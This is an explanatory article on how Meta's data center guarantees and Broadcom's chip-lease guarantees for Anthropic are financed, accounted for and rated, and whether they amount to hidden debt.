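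The biggest change was in how Meta's bankers sold the debt. In Louisiana they had relied on one very large lender, while for El Paso they arranged calls with a range of bond investors before setting a price. A wider sale spreads the risk among more lenders, but it also exposes the deal to investors' current views of AI debt. The trade publication Capacity took the El Paso bond as the clearest evidence so far that lenders had begun to distinguish between AI projects. Meta had kept nearly all of the contract terms from Louisiana, but they were evidently not enough to secure a similar price.

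### What Meta has disclosed about its exposure

In its accounts for the first quarter of 2026, Meta reported a maximum exposure to loss of $45.99 billion on the Louisiana venture. Meta gave figures for three of the four parts of that total, and the fourth is the remainder.

| Part of the exposure | Amount at the end of March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Highest guarantee threshold | about $28 billion |
| Rent for the first lease terms | $12.31 billion |
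| Value of Meta's stake | $2.37 billion |
| Money Meta still has to contribute | about $3.3 billion |
| Total | $45.99 billion |

The total had hardly changed from $45.95 billion three months earlier, even though Meta's stake had grown by more than half a billion dollars. As Meta pays for construction, money moves from the last part of the total to the third.

Meta is very unlikely to lose the full amount, because the parts peak at different times. It would finish paying the first four years of rent in 2033, and the guarantee threshold would have fallen by then. The rent also buys the use of a data center, so it is a loss only if Meta does not need the space.

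Meta recorded no liability for the guarantee in those accounts, which it closed four months before announcing El Paso. On the same basis, the Texas venture would add $13 billion for the guarantee and $2.8 billion for Meta's share of the costs. That brings the exposure on the two campuses to about $62 billion, including $41 billion for the two guarantees. The total excludes rent in El Paso, which Meta's announcement does not disclose.

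Meta's ability to pay also depends on its other obligations. It had $90.3 billion of cash and marketable securities and $83.7 billion of debt, according to a summary of its July 2026 earnings call by Longport, a broker. The two guarantees equal about half of that debt, and Meta could have paid them in full from its cash and securities. Two large legal liabilities have since weakened its position. In August, Meta agreed to pay American states and territories up to $18.59 billion, mostly to settle claims about harm to teenagers' mental health. In October 2026, a judge imposed a $25 billion penalty on Meta for violating New Mexico's consumer protection law, which Meta intends to appeal (Rijo, 2026, *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*).

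The two legal bills could total about $43.6 billion, slightly more than the two guarantees. The penalty may shrink on appeal, and much of the settlement is payable over ten years, so neither currently threatens Meta's ability to honor the guarantees. But Meta would have to pay the legal bills and any claims on the guarantees from the same money. It can usually delay a claim on the guarantees by renewing its leases, but it can't choose when a court orders it to pay.

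### Why Meta chose this structure

Meta's stated reasons are speed and flexibility. It told investors that the Louisiana venture would help it meet its needs "as AI markets and technologies develop", and it described the guarantee as a way to balance the option of leaving "in a cost-efficient manner". When it announced El Paso, it also said it wanted to diversify its sources of finance. According to Longport's summary of the July call, Meta also prefers cheap, long-term funding for long-lived assets.

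If Meta had built Hyperion alone and no longer needed it in 2033, it could have sold the campus and absorbed any loss. Under the venture it can also leave, but the guarantee makes it cover any loss in the campus's value below the threshold. The main benefit to Meta is that it doesn't have to raise the money at the start. It has also given up most of the gain if data centers become more valuable, because Blue Owl's funds own 80 percent of the venture.

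Raising money elsewhere helped Meta because its capital spending left it little cash. In the second quarter of 2026, its capital expenditure was $31.1 billion and its free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, was only $784 million. At that rate, Meta would have needed almost a year to save its $2.8 billion share of El Paso's costs and more than four years to save the whole $14 billion.

None of these reasons concerns the balance sheet, though Meta clearly benefited there too. According to Quinn Emanuel, Meta sold $30 billion of ordinary bonds only days after completing the Louisiana deal, so the venture added to its own borrowing rather than replacing it. An investor who looked only at the new bonds would have seen about half of the money lenders had just provided on the strength of Meta's credit.

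The structure costs more than borrowing directly. City AM's *Big Tech buries billions in AI debt as bubble fears mount* puts Meta's extra financing costs for the $27 billion at roughly $6.5 billion. Spread evenly over the bond's 24 years, that is about 1 percentage point a year on the full amount, a plausible premium for debt that is rated one step lower and is harder to trade. Meta would bear the extra cost through its rent, so it would pay less of it if it left early. Some of the $6.5 billion therefore buys the right to leave, though City AM attributes the whole cost to keeping the borrowing off the balance sheet. An outsider cannot tell how much Meta valued that right compared with the accounting benefit.

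Meta could use the same structure again. In December 2026, Schmedders still named only Hyperion and El Paso as Meta ventures of this kind. A third might show up early in Meta's accounts, because Meta reclassified the land and unfinished buildings in Louisiana as held for sale before that deal. In March 2026 it did the same with $1.48 billion of data center assets, which it planned to contribute to a venture with an outside partner within a year. It did not name the site, but it announced the El Paso venture four months later.

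## What has Broadcom guaranteed for Anthropic's chips?

Broadcom's guarantees cover computer chips leased by another company, Anthropic, and chips lose value much faster than Meta's buildings. Broadcom guaranteed up to $29 billion for Big Sky in June 2026 and up to about $43.5 billion in a second guarantee in October. Their combined maximum exceeds the $70 billion that had worried bond investors in August.

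### How the money moves in Big Sky

The chips are tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designs for AI work with Broadcom's help. Anthropic wanted enough of them to use more than 1 gigawatt of power. In early May, Bloomberg's *Apollo, Blackstone Weigh $35 Billion Financing for Broadcom* (2026) named Apollo and another large investment firm, Blackstone, as possible lenders. They completed the deal a month later. Communications Today's *Apollo wraps up $35B debt to buy AI chips for Anthropic*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report, gives the fullest account of the terms. The deal works like this:

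1. Atlas SP Partners, Apollo's structured-finance unit, sets up a special-purpose vehicle and invests $800 million in it, which makes Atlas the vehicle's owner.
2. The vehicle takes over agreements to buy racks (cabinets) of TPUs, along with Anthropic's agreements to lease them. Broadcom arranged this transfer on 8 June.
3. The vehicle borrows about $34.5 billion from private lenders, drawing the money in installments.
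4. The racks go into data centers run by Fluidstack, starting in mid-2026. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* lists reported sites in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana.
5. Anthropic pays rent for five years, and the vehicle passes it on to the lenders.

The borrowing has three layers, and Broadcom guarantees two of them.

| Layer | Amount | Interest rate | Guaranteed by Broadcom? |
|---|---|---|---|
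| A1 notes | about $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasuries | Yes |
| A2 notes | about $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B notes | about $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |
| Atlas's equity | $0.8 billion | None fixed | No |

Banks bought the A1 notes. The buyers of the A2 notes included Athene, an insurer that Apollo owns. Apollo and Blackstone sold roughly half of all the debt to other investors.

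The B notes and the equity provide about 15 percent of the money, and they take losses before the guaranteed notes do. If Anthropic had defaulted as soon as the vehicle had bought all the chips, Broadcom would have had to pay only if the chips sold for more than about 15 percent below what they cost, which is a small margin for chips. Broadcom is protected mostly by the repayment schedule, since the rent should repay the guaranteed notes completely within five years.

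### What the gap in interest rates shows

The same chips and the same tenant back the A2 and B notes, but the B notes pay 2.75 percentage points more. This gap roughly measures the guarantee's value. On $30 billion of guaranteed notes, it comes to $825 million in the first year and would total about $2.5 billion over five years if the vehicle repaid a fifth of the debt each year.

That figure could be too high, because the B notes take losses first and would have paid more interest than the A notes even without a guarantee. It could also be too low, because lenders accepted 8.5 percent on only $4.5 billion of B notes and might have wanted a much higher rate to lend Anthropic another $30 billion on the same terms. Even the B notes may have been hard to sell. Bloomberg reported that investors paid full price, but The Paypers, citing the Financial Times, describes a discount of 1 to 2 percent,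 which would raise the yield to about 9 percent.

Lenders had little information about Anthropic. It had never issued bonds and was losing money, and some investors had to bid without seeing its accounts, according to Zhang Yaqi's Wallstreetcn article *以担保换订单* ("Trading a guarantee for orders"). Buyers of the A notes could instead rely on Broadcom, whose accounts are public.

Even with the guarantee, the A2 notes carry a higher interest rate than Broadcom's own debt. Broadcom's interest expense in the six months to early May was about $1.6 billion on $65 billion of debt, or just under 5 percent a year. The comparison is loose because much of that debt is older, but investors have good reasons to want a higher rate on the A2 notes. They may have to wait for a sale of the chips before Broadcom pays them. They also have to keep money ready because the vehicle borrows in installments, which reduces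 their return and led some investors to decline to take part.

### Why reports give $29, $30 and $31 billion

The highest figure comes from an earlier version of the deal. According to Augment, Apollo and Blackstone offered investors a package of about $36 billion, including $31 billion of guaranteed notes ($6 billion of A1 notes and $25 billion of A2 notes). In the final version, the A2 notes fell to $24 billion, which reduced the guaranteed total to $30 billion.

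The best figure is $29 billion, from Broadcom's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the US securities regulator. Broadcom doesn't explain why this is less than the $30 billion of notes. The most likely reason is that Anthropic will start paying rent on the first racks before the last ones arrive. If that rent has repaid $1 billion of the debt by the time the vehicle finishes borrowing, the guaranteed debt never exceeds $29 billion. Rounding could also explain some of the difference.

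Broadcom disclosed the guarantee in one paragraph at the end of the notes to its accounts, without naming Anthropic or Apollo. Apollo did not mention the guarantee in its announcement of the deal.

### What makes Broadcom pay

Broadcom's deficiency guarantee applies if Anthropic misses its rent for a certain period and a sale of the chips then doesn't raise enough to repay the A1 and A2 notes. Broadcom covers the whole shortfall on those notes but doesn't cover the B notes, according to Bloomberg, Quartz and Zhang.

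The guarantee must cover more than the interest that The Paypers describes, because Broadcom could have to pay $29 billion and interest on $30 billion of notes comes to only about $5 billion over five years. Broadcom's description of the guarantee as a backstop for "the customer's lease obligations" is also confusing, because it suggests that the guarantee covers all of Anthropic's rent. The rent must total at least $40 billion to repay every layer of debt with interest, while the $29 billion ceiling matches only the principal of the guaranteed notes.

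Broadcom covers the debt left after a sale, including unpaid interest. Zhang describes this shortfall as the remaining principal and interest, and Bloomberg describes it as the full value owed to the A1 and A2 investors.

Broadcom can also take over the lease if Anthropic defaults. It would then pay the rent, and the lenders would receive interest and principal on schedule. This may be what the Financial Times meant. Taking over the lease would make sense if Broadcom had another customer for the chips, or if it expected prices for used chips to recover from a slump. But the rent also pays the holders of the B notes, to whom Broadcom promised nothing. Broadcom would presumably compare that extra cost with what it would lose in a quick sale.

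Google supports Anthropic's leases at five data centers, the buildings where the chips will go, according to Zhang, who cites the technology news site The Information. But neither Broadcom's filing nor any of the detailed accounts of Big Sky names Google as a guarantor of the chip leases, so Broadcom appears to bear that risk alone.

Google's support could still help Broadcom indirectly. The chips generate rent only once they have a building with power, and a person involved told The Information that the chip leases start when the data centers are ready. Google would also be the obvious buyer for used TPUs, since it designed them and runs its own services on them, but it has not promised to buy any.

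### A plan for 20 gigawatts

Broadcom presented Big Sky as the first deal of a program called the AI XPV Platform. The name comes from XPU, Broadcom's term for its custom AI chips. Apollo and Blackstone are the first investors. The program is meant to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity through 2028 for AI developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. Big Sky covers a little more than 1 gigawatt.

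At Big Sky's price, 20 gigawatts of chips and equipment would cost about $700 billion. If senior debt made up the same share as in Big Sky, it would come to about $600 billion. Long reported a much lower Bank of America estimate of $370 billion of senior debt by mid-2029, but the two figures are compatible if the bank meant debt still outstanding at that date. If the vehicles borrowed $600 billion at an even pace from mid-2026 to the end of 2028 and repaid each loan in equal installments over five years, they would still owe about $390 billion in mid-2029. The bank therefore seems to assume that the platform will come close to its target, which is far from certain.

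Broadcom has guaranteed essentially all of the senior debt in its first two deals. If it kept doing so, its guarantees could approach $370 billion, more than five times the $70 billion reported in August.

### The second deal

On 20 August, five days after its report on the $70 billion, Bloomberg reported that Broadcom was in talks on a new financing of $60 billion to $100 billion for chips for Anthropic and other companies. TNW's *Broadcom seeks more than $60bn in debt to fund AI chips* puts the proposed split at $60 billion to $70 billion of senior debt and about $30 billion of junior debt. Broadcom would guarantee part of the senior debt, and the money might come in stages.

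The financiers announced a $63 billion deal for Anthropic alone on 26 October. A new special-purpose vehicle will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). Broadcom supports an amount equal to the whole first-lien debt, which has first claim on the equipment. KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters report, puts that debt at about $43.5 billion, citing two people familiar with the deal.

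| | Big Sky | October deal |
|---|---|---|
| Total financing | about $35 billion | $63 billion |
| Led by | Apollo and Blackstone | Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone |
| Senior debt | about $30 billion | about $43.5 billion |
| Senior share of the total | about 85% | about 69% |
| Ceiling of Broadcom's guarantee | $29 billion | about $43.5 billion |
| Chips arrive | From mid-2026 | From 2027 |

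The October deal is binding, and the lead financiers have committed to provide the money, though most of it has probably not been paid out yet. According to AiSeek's *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (2026), Broadcom filed a notice the next day under the heading companies use for new debts and off-balance-sheet obligations. If the vehicle borrows as the equipment arrives, as in Big Sky, Broadcom's exposure will start to build in 2027.

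The new guarantee is larger, but Broadcom has more protection because about 31 percent of the financing ranks below the guaranteed debt, roughly twice the share in Big Sky. If the whole $63 billion pays for equipment, Broadcom would lose money only if the equipment sold for at least 31 percent or so less than it cost. The reports do not explain who wanted the change. Broadcom may have asked for more protection, or lenders may have become more willing to hold junior debt that depends on Anthropic.

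Another deal may follow fairly soon. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced that it would take several gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027. Broadcom's filing gives the amount as 3.5 gigawatts (Tom's Hardware, *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*). At Big Sky's price of roughly $35 billion per gigawatt, $63 billion pays for about half of that. This is only a rough estimate because the newer chips may cost more or less per gigawatt.

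Broadcom's two guarantees are capped at a combined $72.5 billion, more than the $65 billion of debt it reported in May. Adding the October guarantee raises the August total of potential hidden credit obligations from $70 billion to about $113.5 billion. The two guarantees are unlikely to peak at the same time, because Anthropic should have repaid part of Big Sky before the new vehicle finishes borrowing.

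### Broadcom may also lend Anthropic money

KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, also a Reuters report, describes an agreement under which Broadcom or a partner it chooses would also lend Anthropic up to $42 billion. Anthropic disclosed the agreement in its prospectus, the document it published before selling shares to the public. The loans would be convertible notes, which lenders can exchange for Anthropic shares, and could finance about a third of Anthropic's $125.2 billion commitment to lease TPU capacity for five years.

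This goes further than a guarantee, because Broadcom would pay even if nobody defaulted. Anthropic did not expect to sell any notes before its stock market listing, which it completed in November 2026, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Broadcom has some security, because Anthropic put cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit in April and may have to add more.

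Adding the $42 billion to the $72.5 billion would overstate Broadcom's maximum loss, because the two amounts overlap. When Anthropic borrows a dollar from Broadcom to pay rent on guaranteed chips, most of that dollar repays debt that Broadcom has guaranteed. Broadcom then has less exposure under the guarantee, but Anthropic owes it more directly. Its total exposure stays roughly the same, but Broadcom has paid out cash and has to collect it from Anthropic.

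The loans may not prevent a default. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that some defaults could make much of its lease debt due immediately and restrict its use of the $42 billion. It could borrow from Broadcom to avoid falling behind, but it might not be able to borrow to catch up after a default.

### Why Broadcom took the risk

In March 2026, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, was still wary of using the company's balance sheet for such guarantees, according to Zhang's account of The Information's reporting. Tan changed course as Nvidia used similar financing to sell more of its chips. Broadcom asked Morgan Stanley for a structure that would help it sell chips without adding much debt to its books. The bank arranged the deal, advised Broadcom and lent money to some of the investors, so it earned money from several sides of it.

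SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom reportedly seeking up to $100B in debt financing* (2026) puts Broadcom's expected 2027 revenue from AI chips at more than $100 billion, with Anthropic reportedly providing over 40 percent. At the 62 percent operating margin that Broadcom's semiconductor business earned in the quarter to early May, $35 billion of sales would produce about $22 billion of operating profit. The margin on complete racks is probably lower, because they include parts bought from other companies, but even half that profit would pay for a substantial claim on the guarantee.

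How good a deal the guarantee is for Broadcom depends on what Anthropic would have done without it. If Anthropic would have bought the same chips with more expensive loans, Broadcom took on up to $29 billion of risk to save its customer a few billion dollars in interest. If Anthropic would have bought Nvidia's chips or waited, the guarantee earned Broadcom most of the profit on the order. Tan evidently feared losing sales to Nvidia, but Anthropic wanted computing power so badly that it might well have found the money elsewhere.

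If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can look for a new tenant, and it knows the companies that might want the chips. A bank that had given the same guarantee would have a harder time finding a tenant.

### Why it is a larger gamble than Nvidia's

The Information called the arrangement a bigger gamble for Broadcom than for Nvidia because Broadcom lacks Nvidia's "deep pockets". In early May, Broadcom had $19.6 billion in cash, less than a third of its debt and about two-thirds of the Big Sky ceiling.

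However, Broadcom's cash is growing quickly. Broadcom (2026) reported free cash flow of $13.7 billion for the three months to 2 August. At that rate, it could generate the $29 billion in a little over two quarters. In an emergency, it could also cut its dividends and share buybacks, which took $14.6 billion in the first half of its financial year. Big Sky therefore looks affordable on its own. But the two guarantees together equal more than five quarters of free cash flow at the same rate, which would be a serious strain if a large part of both fell due at once.

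Broadcom's dependence on Anthropic makes the strain worse. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would face a claim on its guarantees and probably lose its biggest AI customer, so its cash flow would shrink just as the claim came due. It might also struggle to collect on any convertible notes it had bought. Nvidia sells to a much wider range of companies, so the failure of one customer would hurt it less.

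The used chips may also be harder to sell. Most AI companies have Nvidia's chips in their data centers, and relatively few have software ready for TPUs. Google could buy many of the used TPUs, but a single dominant buyer can push for a low price.

The rating agencies were only mildly concerned about Big Sky. S&P judged it slightly negative for Broadcom's credit. Miller (2026), in *Understanding Broadcom's $35 Billion AI Financing and Its Implications for Investors*, reports that Broadcom kept its A- rating, three steps above the lowest investment grade. Moody's called Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that the risk would grow if it did several such deals in a short time; the first two deals were less than five months apart.

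Broadcom expects its AI chip revenue to reach about $115 billion in its 2027 financial year and $230 billion in 2028. If it does, Broadcom could fairly easily manage even $72.5 billion of guarantees. But customers like Anthropic need to borrow to buy that many chips, and lenders have so far wanted Broadcom to guarantee most of the money. To reach those sales, Broadcom would probably have to give many more guarantees, unless Anthropic becomes creditworthy enough to borrow without them.

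## Why do the guarantees not appear as debt on the balance sheet?

Neither Meta nor Broadcom borrowed the money, so neither reports it as debt. But a company may still have to record an obligation for money that someone else borrowed. The Financial Accounting Standards Board sets the accounting rules for American companies in its Accounting Standards Codification (ASC), which is organized by numbered topic. Five of these topics are relevant to the guarantees.

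| Question | Rule | Meta's guarantees | Broadcom's guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the guarantor control the vehicle? | ASC 810 | No, in Meta's judgment | Apparently not |
| Is a lease renewal "reasonably certain"? | ASC 842 | Open until the leases begin | Not relevant, since Anthropic is the tenant |
| Is a payment "probable"? | ASC 842 and 450 | No, in Meta's judgment | ASC 326 probably applies instead |
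| What was the promise worth at the start? | ASC 460 | Exempt, as part of a lease | Broadcom should record this value |
| What loss should the guarantor expect? | ASC 326 | Does not apply | Broadcom should probably record this too |

Meta records nothing for its guarantees under these rules. Broadcom should have to record something, but far less than $29 billion, and not as debt.

### Who controls the vehicle

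A company that controls another must consolidate it, which means adding all of the other company's assets and debts to its own accounts. Control usually comes from owning most of the shares. That test works badly for special-purpose vehicles, because one party can own all the shares while another carries nearly all the risk. ASC 810 therefore requires a company to consolidate such a vehicle if it both has the power to direct the activities that most affect the vehicle's results and could bear significant losses or receive significant benefits from the vehicle.

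The guarantee alone exposes Meta to significant losses in Louisiana, so the answer depends on whether Meta controls the venture. Blue Owl's funds own 80 percent of it, which supports Meta's view that it is not in control. But Meta alone decides whether to renew its leases, and few decisions will affect the value of the campus as much.

Meta's auditor, EY, found the question "especially challenging", according to *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026), an article in IFR, a trade magazine for bankers. EY approved the accounts but listed the question as a critical audit matter, a label auditors use for their hardest judgments. IFR describes this as raising red flags, which is a little strong, since the label is not an objection.

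Even if Meta had to consolidate the venture, the $27 billion of bonds might stay off its balance sheet. If Beignet holds only Blue Owl's stake, as seems likely, the bonds are a debt of Meta's partner rather than of the venture. Meta would have to add the campus to its assets, but it would report the bonds only if it also had to consolidate Beignet.

In Big Sky, Atlas owns the vehicle but has only $800 million at stake, while Broadcom could lose $29 billion. As long as Anthropic pays its rent, the vehicle requires few decisions. After a default, someone would have to decide whether to sell the chips or lease them again, and that decision would largely determine the losses. Companies must keep reviewing who has control, so if Broadcom took charge at that point, it might have to consolidate the vehicle. All of the vehicle's remaining debt would then appear on Broadcom's balance sheet, including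 the B notes, which Broadcom never guaranteed.

### How a likely renewal can count for nothing

A tenant records a lease as a liability when it gets the use of the property, not when it signs. Meta's Louisiana leases begin in 2029, so even the $12.3 billion of rent for the first terms is not on its balance sheet yet. David Gonzales, an accounting analyst at Moody's, said that companies with such leases have not "avoided a liability through structuring", because they will record the rent once the buildings are ready (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Moody's flags $662 billion risk*).

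Renewals are harder to account for. Under ASC 842, a tenant counts the rent for a later term only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew. Gonzales and Drake (2026), in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk*, put that threshold at a probability of more than 70 percent. The rule rarely caused trouble when American data center leases ran for 10 to 15 years. Some AI tenants now sign for only four years, partly because their chips last four to six. Renewing the lease then also means buying new chips, and Gonzales and Drake accept that a company can justifiably call renewal uncertain.

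A residual value guarantee covers the opposite case, in which the tenant leaves. The tenant counts a payment under the guarantee only if it is "probable", which in American accounting means likely. ASC 450, the general rule for contingent liabilities, also requires a payment to be probable, and the company must be able to estimate the amount. Meta pays only if it leaves, so as long as it thinks it will probably renew, a payment cannot be probable, however far the property's value has fallen.

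Moody's main criticism is that a company can judge a lease renewal likely but not reasonably certain, and then record neither the later rent nor the guarantee as a liability.

Suppose a tenant has a four-year lease at $3 billion a year, with options to renew at the same rent. The tenant has guaranteed that the building will be worth $24 billion at the end of the first term, but it will almost certainly be worth only $18 billion. Leaving would therefore cost $6 billion, and renewing for four years would cost $12 billion. The rules don't define "probable" as a percentage, so the table uses 70 percent for both tests. The table leaves out discounting.

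| Chance of renewal | Chance of leaving | Liability for the next four years' rent | Liability for the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | $12 billion | $0 |
| 60% | 40% | $0 | $0 |
| 20% | 80% | $0 | $6 billion |

In the middle case, the tenant records nothing on its balance sheet, although it must pay either $12 billion or $6 billion. Its expected payment is $9.6 billion (60 percent of $12 billion plus 40 percent of $6 billion). Not all of that would be a loss, because the rent would buy four more years in the building.

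Several renewals in a row widen the gap. If a tenant has an 80 percent chance of renewing each time, the chance that it will stay for a third term is 64 percent, which is below the threshold. The tenant would record only eight years of rent, although the lease could run for 20 years and would last about 13 on average.

The tests also make a tenant record either nothing or the full expected shortfall. The middle-case tenant could see that shortfall grow from $6 billion to $10 billion without recording anything. If it then decided it would probably leave, it would have to record the whole $10 billion at once, quite possibly in a year when its business was already doing badly. The international lease standard, IFRS 16, is stricter. It requires a tenant to count what it expects to pay under a residual value guarantee, whether or not payment is probable.

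Meta's conclusion that a payment is "not probable" looks reasonable for now. Gonzales and Drake consider it normal for such a guarantee to have little or no value before the tenant has moved in. They worry more about the 2030s, when Meta would not have to update its estimate of the payment as long as renewal remained uncertain, so investors might not see the expected cost rising.

### Why Broadcom's guarantee is different

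In Big Sky, Broadcom is a guarantor rather than the tenant. It has promised to cover another company's failure to pay, and the accounting rules for such a promise are stricter. Under ASC 460, a guarantor must record the fair value of its promise at the start, even if it will probably never have to pay. Fair value is roughly what it would charge an unrelated party for the same promise. Gonzales and Drake point out that a residual value guarantee in a lease is exempt from this rule, which is why Meta has no such entry.

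The amount Broadcom records for the guarantee should be much smaller than its maximum exposure of $29 billion. The guarantee seems to save about $2.5 billion of interest over five years, which is worth a little over $2 billion today. If that is close to the guarantee's fair value, Broadcom would record less than a tenth of its maximum exposure, and would reduce the amount as the exposure declined. It should also report slightly less revenue from the chips at first, because part of their price is in effect payment for the guarantee.

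The credit-loss rules, ASC 326, probably add a second amount. A company that guarantees someone's debt must estimate its expected loss over the life of the guarantee, including unlikely losses. If Broadcom saw a 10 percent chance of a default that would cost it $4 billion, it would record $400 million, while an equally unlikely payment by Meta would add nothing to Meta's liabilities.

The balance sheet that investors had in August could not include Broadcom's guarantee, because Broadcom signed the agreement about a month after its second quarter ended. It could only describe the guarantee in a note. Its balance sheet for 2 August was the first that could include an entry, but the entry would belong among other liabilities, so an investor who looked only at reported debt would miss it.

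### What the notes contain

Companies must describe these commitments even when they record no liability. A guarantor like Broadcom must disclose the most it could have to pay, even if the chance of paying is remote. A tenant must describe the terms of any residual value guarantee, and a company with a large interest in a vehicle it does not consolidate must disclose its maximum exposure to loss.

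| What a reader can usually find | What is usually missing |
|---|---|
| The maximum payment | The likely payment and its probability |
| The main events that trigger it | The full contract, with every condition |
| How long the guarantee lasts | The maximum for each later year |
| Whether the company has recorded a liability | The current value of the building or chips |

Investors may need to read more than one document to find all of this. Gonzales and Drake reprint two of Meta's descriptions of the Louisiana guarantee. The description in the September 2025 accounts gives the guarantee's length, while the one in the December accounts omits it but adds Meta's judgment that payments are not probable. Gonzales and Drake advise investors to check the note on future contractual commitments as well as the one on leases.

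Investors need the missing items to estimate a loss. Without them, a reader of Meta's notes can't tell whether leaving Louisiana in 2033 would cost $10 billion or nothing.

### How the rating agencies count the guarantees

Rating agencies calculate their own adjusted figure for a company's debt, which can include leases and other commitments. Whether they count guarantees matters for Meta, whose guarantees equal about half of its reported debt. Moody's and S&P decide case by case, so investors have no standard percentage of guarantees to add to reported debt.

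Moody's normally adds a guarantee to a company's debt at the fair value recorded on the company's balance sheet, if the amount is large enough to matter. Meta records no fair value for its guarantee, so this method adds nothing to its debt. Gonzales and Drake warned in February 2026 that Moody's might therefore make a special adjustment, based on the cash it expects a company to pay through renewals, the guarantee or both. Gonzales told IFR that the current accounting was "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction". He objected four months after the deal because Meta did not publish its fuller description until February.

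The warning did not lead to a wave of downgrades. In July, Moody's described the hyperscalers' off-balance-sheet deals as equivalent to debt but saw no imminent risk to their ratings, according to *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can't last forever* (Ma, 2026). By September, it was including guarantees in a count of five companies' off-balance-sheet obligations, which came to about $2.8 trillion, according to *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (All-Weather Media, 2026). Including guarantees in that total does not by itself add them to a company's debt.

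S&P had been more lenient, adding nothing to Meta's debt for the Louisiana guarantee in October 2025. It cited "significant headroom" between the guarantee and an outside appraisal of the campus, and expected the property to be worth enough that Meta would owe nothing even if it left. S&P acknowledged that the site's importance to Meta would normally be a reason to treat the venture as part of Meta, but decided that Meta had enough freedom to leave. IFR reports that Beignet had hired S&P for this analysis. This arrangement is usual, but it gives a rating agency a reason to be accommodating.

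The appraisal is weak support for recording no liability. The campus had not yet opened, and Meta is most likely to leave when it and its rivals need fewer data centers. An earlier appraisal would then prove too high. S&P's analysts also thought the project itself fairly risky, according to The Information, and the guarantee was among the features that raised the bonds' rating to A+. Meta could still be right that it will probably never have to pay, because a guarantee can be valuable to bondholders even if it is unlikely to be used. But the less likely S&P considered a shortfall, the less the guarantee should have helped the rating.

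S&P's tone hardened during 2026. After the first-quarter results, it said it was adjusting hyperscalers' debt for obligations "that behave like debt even if they're not classified as such", according to The DESK's *Ratings & Analysis* (2026). Oracle was affected most: in July, S&P cut its rating to BBB-, the lowest investment grade, after including $260 billion of leases that had not yet started in its debt calculation, according to PPC Land. In late August, S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) listed residual value guarantees among the structures that complicate credit analysis. S&P did not say in any of these statements that it had begun to count Meta's guarantee.

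The effect of an extra obligation on a company's credit rating depends on how close its debt is to the level that could trigger a downgrade. S&P would consider downgrading Oracle if its adjusted debt passed 4.5 times its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA), Bao Yilong reports on Wallstreetcn. For Microsoft, which has the highest possible rating, the limit is only about one times EBITDA.

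In July 2026 Fitch, the third large rating agency, concentrated on the project bonds rather than the guarantors' own debt. It thought investors were relying too much on famous names. Projects with Google's support were rated from investment grade to nearly junk, depending on how binding the promises were, according to Longport. A project with Oracle as tenant earned the highest rating, although Oracle had the weakest finances, because Oracle had promised to pay the rent unconditionally. Unconditional promises are also the hardest kind to keep off a balance sheet, so the promises that make project bonds safer tend to make the guarantor look more indebted.

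Rating agencies may not know about every guarantee. In October 2026 Mark Habib, S&P's global head for digital infrastructure, told reporters that there was probably "more (debt) out there that we are not seeing". He said S&P may have no way to see an obligation if the company doesn't report it and S&P doesn't rate the transaction behind it (Jones, 2026, *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*). Habib didn't estimate the amount and saw no need to change any ratings, which he thought were more at risk from disappointing profits.

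Habib's remark applies to promises too small for a very large company to have to describe. A $300 million guarantee would hardly matter to Meta, but dozens of them across the industry could add up to a large sum. The remark does not apply to the $70 billion, since Meta and Broadcom disclosed all three guarantees.

### Whether "hidden" is the right word

Mariya Entina of DoubleLine sees these structures as gaming the system. In *Closing A New Accounting Loophole Residual Value Guarantees* (2026), New Constructs also accuses Meta of using its guarantee to hide billions of dollars of potential liabilities, though the firm sells accounting research and has an interest in finding such loopholes. A technology analyst at a large bank, quoted anonymously by IFR, thought the motive was obvious and asked, "Why else would they be doing these things?" Before completing its deal, Meta consulted Moody's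 and S&P to make sure that the structure would not harm its rating, according to a column in the Macau Daily Times.

Ma points out that the practice is lawful and that companies often describe it in the notes to their financial statements. Ma adds that much of this "hidden debt" will reach the balance sheet when the data centers open. That is true of the leases, but the guarantees may never appear there.

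The guarantees also differ from debt in substance. Meta would have to repay a loan in full whatever happened to the campus, but it may never owe anything under the guarantee. That difference shrinks as the campus loses value. If no other tenant wanted it, Meta would have to keep paying rent or hand over most of the threshold amount, and either way most of the money would go to bondholders. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements call such arrangements "shadow borrowing", a term that fits this outcome much better than one in which the campus keeps its value.

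Lenders do not seem to have been misled by the accounting. The Macau Daily Times column argues that fund managers such as Pimco regard Beignet as a Meta subsidiary whatever the accounts show. Meta's ordinary bonds also fell in price shortly after the deal, though Meta's large sale of ordinary bonds at about the same time could also have lowered the price.

Anyone can look up the guarantees and their maximum size, so neither is hidden. The word is a fairer description of their likely cost, because Meta knows how its thresholds fall from year to year and what its appraisers think the campus is worth, while buyers of its ordinary bonds have to guess.

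## Which obligations does the $70 billion leave out?

The $70 billion covers only two guarantors, Meta and Broadcom. It leaves out Google, whose support for data center leases was already larger than Meta's two guarantees, and Nvidia, which signed a guarantee of up to $105 billion two days after Bloomberg's report. The technology companies' own future rent and purchases, which run to trillions of dollars, are separate because they carry a different kind of risk.

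### Nvidia's $500 billion program

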